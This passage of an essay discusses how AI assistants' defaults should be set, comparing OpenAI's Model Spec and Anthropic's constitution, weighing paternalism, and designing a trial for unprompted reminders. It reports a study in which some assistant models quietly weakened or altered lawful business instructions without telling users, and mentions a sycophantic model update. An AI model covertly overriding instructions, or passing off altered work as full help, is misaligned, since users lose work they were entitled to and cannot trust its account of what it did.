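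Newer methods try to learn from users' follow-up messages, which are more informative than an emoji. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on these messages. In a sample of 10,000 exchanges, about 82% of the follow-up messages contained no explicit feedback, and 17% contained complaints or corrections. Most of the messages without explicit feedback were new, unrelated requests, which made up about 70% of the whole sample. Someone who changes the subject may be satisfied or may have given up. Some of the complaints came from people whose requests the assistant had rightly refused.

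The results of training on follow-up messages are mixed. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using the content of people's feedback improved answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports clearer gains from a method that also draws on each user's earlier conversations, and argues for assistants that learn continually from the people using them. Continual learning would let developers correct mistakes quickly. But expert testers would have less chance to object to an assistant that changes every day than they had in April 2025, when they could at least try a finished version before its release.

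### What usage data would have caught

The history of texting is a strong argument for watching what people do. The planners of SMS could have learned from the records of an early trial that people were writing to their friends, even if those people couldn't have explained the appeal. Ratings can also reveal preferences that people haven't stated. In PRISM, people favoured longer answers, although the survey hadn't asked about length.

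Even so, message counts would have understated demand for as long as British networks blocked texts to their rivals' customers.

The forecasters who expected little from texting trusted a theory about what the medium was good for and paid too little attention to what people might do with it. OpenAI had excellent records of what people did, but relied on them too heavily to judge what was good for those people. Daft and Lengel had taken a similar step when they treated top managers' fondness for talk as a sign that talk served them well. The forecasters could have used message counts to correct their predictions, but not to learn whether texting was good for the people who chose it. The count rises by one whether a text keeps a phone-shy man in touch with his friends or replaces a call that a student would have enjoyed.

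## How should an assistant's behaviour be specified when the evidence conflicts?

Users may ask for a feature, switch it off, and later say they were glad of it. More data won't necessarily settle what the assistant should do, because someone still has to decide which of these matters most. Some developers now publish such decisions in a behaviour specification, a written account of how an assistant should act, including its defaults and what users may change. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers have had little independent guidance on writing one.

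### Two published specifications

The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec is dated 29 October 2026, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists no later revision up to 24 November. Anthropic released the constitution for its assistant, Claude, on 21 January 2026, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). The table compares the two documents on five points.

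| | OpenAI's Model Spec (29 October 2026) | Anthropic's constitution (21 January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate requests | Follow their letter and spirit, and check if the user might not endorse them on reflection | Take them "neither interpreted too literally nor too liberally" |
| Deeper goals | Point out "overlooked consequences", but leave the decision to the user | Attend to the "final goals" behind a request, for example by mentioning other bugs in the code |
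| Wellbeing | Act with care for the circumstances of the people affected | Give weight to the user's "long-term flourishing" without being paternalistic |
| Autonomy | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves | Respect users' decisions "within their own life and purview" |
| Engagement | Don't optimise for "immediate approval" | Be engaging only as "a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing" is |

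The documents differ in form. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, says Anthropic had been moving away from a simple list of rules. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes OpenAI's principles as rules of action and Anthropic's document as more concerned with character, and thinks the October revision widened the gap.

The difference may not matter much in an ordinary case. Suppose Ana asks for help with the text to her brother, and her draft includes an angry line about last year's quarrel. Under either document, the assistant could mention that she may regret the line, and should then help her send what she decides to send. OpenAI gives a similar example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email.

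OpenAI argues, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that a model that only follows instructions literally is least useful in situations nobody foresaw. It adds that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own. OpenAI therefore says the model should help people reflect, without treating its prediction of what they will conclude "as a decision the user has already made".

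OpenAI's clearest statements on engagement are older. Its Model Spec of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) barred the assistant from pursuing revenue as a goal of its own. That month OpenAI also added a section on respecting real-world ties, which its *Model Release Notes* describe as discouraging isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant. In March 2026, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) put benefiting users above revenue and above time on the site that does them no good. That leaves open how to tell time that benefits users from time that doesn't, which was the difficulty with the feeds that Kleinberg and colleagues modelled.

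The Model Spec contains a partial rule for conflicts between what people say and what they do. Some of its defaults change only if the user explicitly asks, while weaker ones can change in response to hints such as the user's history. Style should adapt to what people prefer. But Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that GPT should approach questions objectively unless someone asks for a particular perspective, and shouldn't infer such a wish from what it thinks people want to hear. So if Ana keeps rewarding short answers, the assistant may shorten them, but if she keeps rewarding answers that take her side against her brother, it should not treat that as a request to take her side.

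This is a sensible division, since a mistaken guess about length does little harm and Ana can easily correct it, but it doesn't cover everything. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, and someone has to choose each default before any user has expressed a view. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little help with hard cases.

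### Whose judgement should count?

The simplest rule is to follow the user's present choice. If Ana wants to text her brother, the assistant should help her text him. She knows him, her mood and how much time she has, while the assistant knows very little about these things. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that developers can't reliably tell a mistake from an unusual taste by watching what people do, so a developer who tries to correct users' mistakes will sometimes override their tastes. But a present choice may reflect a default, or a forecast as wrong as the one students in Kumar and Epley's study made about telephoning an old friend.

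A second answer is the user's considered judgement, meaning what she would decide if she had the relevant information and time to think. This lets the developer allow for her mistakes while still judging them by her own values. Some evidence suggests that users' considered judgement differs from their immediate reactions in conversations with AI. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found that users tended to give favourable ratings at the time to exchanges that could undermine their own judgement, but poor ratings when they appeared to have acted on what Claude told them. The users who acted may have differed from the rest, so the comparison doesn't show that the same users changed their minds.

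Nobody observes considered judgement directly. An assistant can ask Ana to think again, but it has to first choose what to tell her. She may decide to ring her brother if it mentions that calls tend to go better than people expect, but not if it mentions that he shouted last year. Both facts are relevant, and she might sincerely endorse either decision.

Measuring outcomes avoids this, because a developer can check whether people who called felt closer afterwards, or slept worse, whatever they had expected. It can also reveal an error that nearly everyone makes. But someone has to choose which outcomes to measure. Measuring closeness will tend to favour calls, while measuring stress may favour texts, and neither accounts for Ana's wish to put the news in her own words.

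In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the assumption these answers share, that the target should be some version of what a person prefers. They begin by arguing that a preference leaves out the reasons behind it. Ana and a friend may both prefer texting to calling, one out of kindness to the reader and the other out of fear, but a ranking of text over call doesn't record that difference. Some values may also lack a common scale. Ana might care about honesty with her brother and about peace in the family without having a rate at which she would trade one for the other.

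They also argue that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. Someone who consistently wanted to humiliate her brother would satisfy its requirements. They conclude that developers should align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. Everyone with a stake in that role should, they argue, negotiate and agree on the standards.

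An assistant's behaviour might be specified by its role, as in human professions. A good accountant reminds a client about a tax deadline even if the client hates reminders, but doesn't ring at midnight to stop the client from trying another firm. We know this without surveying clients, although we would learn from their complaints if the standard were failing. Preferences still count as evidence about what the role should involve.

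The negotiation is the weak point. Accountants have had a long time to work out what they owe their clients, but a general assistant may be a secretary, a tutor and a confidant in the same day, and those roles carry different duties. In practice, the company that sells the assistant writes the standards. OpenAI invites the public to say where it disagrees with the new Spec, but OpenAI still makes the final decision. Ana's brother, who has a stake in how an assistant advises her, may not even be a customer.

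### The paternalism objection

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not reason enough to coerce him, partly because he usually knows his situation best, and partly because the life is his to run even when he runs it badly. The second reason would apply even to an assistant that predicted outcomes perfectly. If Ana understands that a call would go well but still wants to text, an assistant that refuses to draft the text has wronged her.

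A related objection is that people don't always have a truer preference to discover. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticised behavioural economists for assuming that inside each error-prone person is a rational one whose preferences they can recover by removing the errors. Ana may have no settled view about how to tell her brother. If so, developers who claim to serve her considered judgement might be serving their own judgement instead.

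That would be worrying with any adviser, but especially with a company that earns more when people use its assistant and whose assistant advises very large numbers of them. Such a company could describe many profitable decisions as being for the user's own good. University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* raises the question of whether loyalty to Anthropic could affect how Claude deals with users who want to compare it with competitors.

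The best-known reply is that developers can't avoid influencing choices. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron*, pointed out that an employer's savings plan must have some default, and argued for one that is likely to help people and leaves them free to opt out. An assistant must also have defaults, since it either sends reminders at first or doesn't. But this justifies choosing a helpful default, not making it hard to change or ignoring someone who has changed it.

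An assistant can also inform Ana without overriding her choice, by telling her once that a call might go better. If it repeats the point every time she opens a text, it is pressuring her, and she may give in just to be left alone.

Sometimes the user has asked for the interference. Ana might expect in October that she will be tempted to text her brother in December, and tell her assistant to press her to ring him instead. When it does, it is following one of her choices over another. She should still be able to cancel the instruction, since she may have learned something in the meantime. If the assistant declines to help her mislead her brother, it is protecting his interests, so Mill's argument doesn't apply.

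None of these replies justifies an assistant secretly overriding people. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful business requests, such as drafting agreed payment terms, and counted how often a model weakened or altered the instructions without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude overrides, about three-quarters of the responses contained an admission that the model had substituted its own judgement.

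Deciding whether a draft has "weakened" an instruction takes some judgement, and the gap was widest in areas such as law and personnel, where a cautious change might have protected someone. But a user who doesn't know about a change can't reject it. Anthropic's constitution describes it as a form of dishonesty to pass off a watered-down answer as full help, so these results are evidence that the behaviour doesn't match the document. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

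### Should an assistant message the user first?

Suppose a developer must decide whether an assistant should start conversations, for instance by reminding Ana on Sunday that she meant to ring her brother. Earlier research on how people react to unrequested messages doesn't show what the default should be. Messaging the brother is a separate question, because the 2025 Model Spec allowed the assistant to advise on a difficulty with someone but never to contact that person on its own initiative to resolve it.

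The developer could begin by listing the features that might matter. The research that Xuan and colleagues review suggests including the user's current activity, the source of the message and how the user has responded to earlier ones. The history of texting suggests adding whether the user can choose the time, whether she can leave the message unanswered, and whether other people could read a private message, such as "ring your brother about the quarrel", on her locked phone. The developer should also record why the assistant sends each message, because a reminder the user requested and a greeting meant to bring her back to the app may arrive at the same time and in the same tone.

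The next step is to ask users about concrete situations, such as "You said on Monday that you should ring your brother. Would you want a reminder at seven on Sunday evening?" This is better than asking "Would you like a more proactive assistant?", which invites agreement, much as the Picturephone interviews did. The PRISM results on specific requests give this step some support, though applying them to reminders is an inference.

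The developer could then run a randomised trial that varies one feature at a time, to avoid the problem in the helpline example, where several features changed together. One group would get no first messages, and another would get reminders at times the assistant picks. A third would get the same reminders at times they choose, and a fourth would get them with the subject hidden until they unlock the phone.

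Such a trial needs about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of people who are glad of the messages, at the usual 5% significance level. Varying one feature at a time can also miss effects that occur only when features are combined. For example, hiding the subject may matter only when the subject is embarrassing. A second trial should therefore combine the features that made a difference in the first.

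The developer should record whether people keep the messages on and later ask them whether they were glad to receive them. Meta's experiments with heart reactions and OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o support measuring more than immediate approval. The developer should follow up with everyone assigned to receive messages, including those who switched them off in the first hour. It should also ask both this group and the group that got no messages about missed commitments, sleep and time with other people. Without that comparison, the developer will know how people felt about the messages but not whether the messages changed anything.

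### One set of figures and four decisions

In a hypothetical example, 60% of users surveyed say they want their assistant to message them first. The developer then turns these messages on for the same users for eight weeks. At the end, 35% still have them on, and 50% say they are glad they received them.

At least 25% of the users must have asked for the messages and then switched them off, and at least 15% must have been glad of them but switched them off anyway. The three totals leave much else undetermined. For example, two different populations could both produce the last two figures.

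| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Kept messages on, glad | 35% | 15% |
| Kept messages on, not glad | 0% | 20% |
| Switched them off, glad | 15% | 35% |
| Switched them off, not glad | 50% | 30% |

In population A, people's use of the switch matched how they felt about the messages in 85% of cases, so the developer could reasonably trust the switch. In population B, it matched in only 45% of cases, perhaps because many people never found the setting and others turned off messages that had already served their purpose. A developer who questioned only people who still had messages on would find that 100% were glad of them in population A and 43% in population B, although the true figure for everyone is 50% in both.

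People who disagree about whose judgement counts would use these figures differently.

| What should count | Decision on these figures | Further data wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Present choice | Off by default, because 65% switched the messages off | How many people would turn them on if they started off, or if they had to pick |
| Considered judgement | No general default yet; let people try the messages, then ask | What people choose after seeing a record of the messages and how they responded |
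| Measured outcomes | Undecided, because 50% doesn't show how much people gained or lost | The size of the effects, compared with the group that got no messages |
| Standards for the role | On for reminders the user requested, off for messages meant to increase use | What users, the people around them and relevant experts expect of a good assistant |

Someone who relied only on the survey would turn the messages on for everybody. Few people would defend that choice after seeing the other two figures, but before the trial the survey would have been the only evidence available.

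The size of the effects could reverse the decision based on outcomes. If each glad user gained 1 unit and each of the others lost 3, the average effect would be 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1. With a gain of 3 and a loss of 1, it would be +1, although 50% of users are glad in both cases. A quick way to switch the messages off would reduce the losses, so the design of the switch partly determines whether the messages do more good than harm.

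The 50% might also be an average of two groups with different preferences. If half the users live alone and 80% of them are glad, while only 20% of the others are, the total is still 50%. A single default would suit one group badly. The people living alone might also enjoy the messages but see less of their friends, so their being glad doesn't settle what is best for them. The ChatGPT trial gives some reason to check this, because heavier use was associated with less human contact. Checking small groups requires a large trial. The developer would need about 15,600 people in each arm to detect the same five-point change among a tenth of the users.

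### A default that is easy to change

Given these figures, a reasonable default is for the assistant to send unprompted messages only after the user agrees to them, and to offer them when they would be useful. When Ana says she ought to ring her brother, the assistant could ask whether she wants a reminder and when. Each reminder would include a button to stop all reminders. After a month, the assistant would ask once whether to continue, since people may leave a setting on only because they never check it.

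The savings-plan research on defaults supports parts of this, as does the research on badly timed messages that Xuan and colleagues review. The choice of "off", the single offer and the monthly question are inferences, and a trial could show that people find the question more annoying than the reminders.

The argument for making an offer rather than staying silent is that a user notices an unwelcome message straight away and can stop it, but has no way of knowing that she missed a useful one. A developer could use the same argument to push any feature on anyone, so the assistant should stop asking once a user refuses.

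The assistant should send unprompted messages only if the user has explicitly agreed to them. If Ana talks to the assistant every night, she may welcome a greeting in the morning, or she may already be talking to it more than she would like. In the Model Spec's terms, this rule would be one of the stronger defaults, which hints can't change.

The developer should change the default if better evidence goes against it. Suppose people who had to choose between on and off mostly chose on, were still glad two months later, and were no worse off than the group without messages, even among those living alone. Then all four positions would favour turning requested reminders on without a separate question. Greetings designed to bring people back to the app would still fail the standard for a good assistant, however many people left them on.
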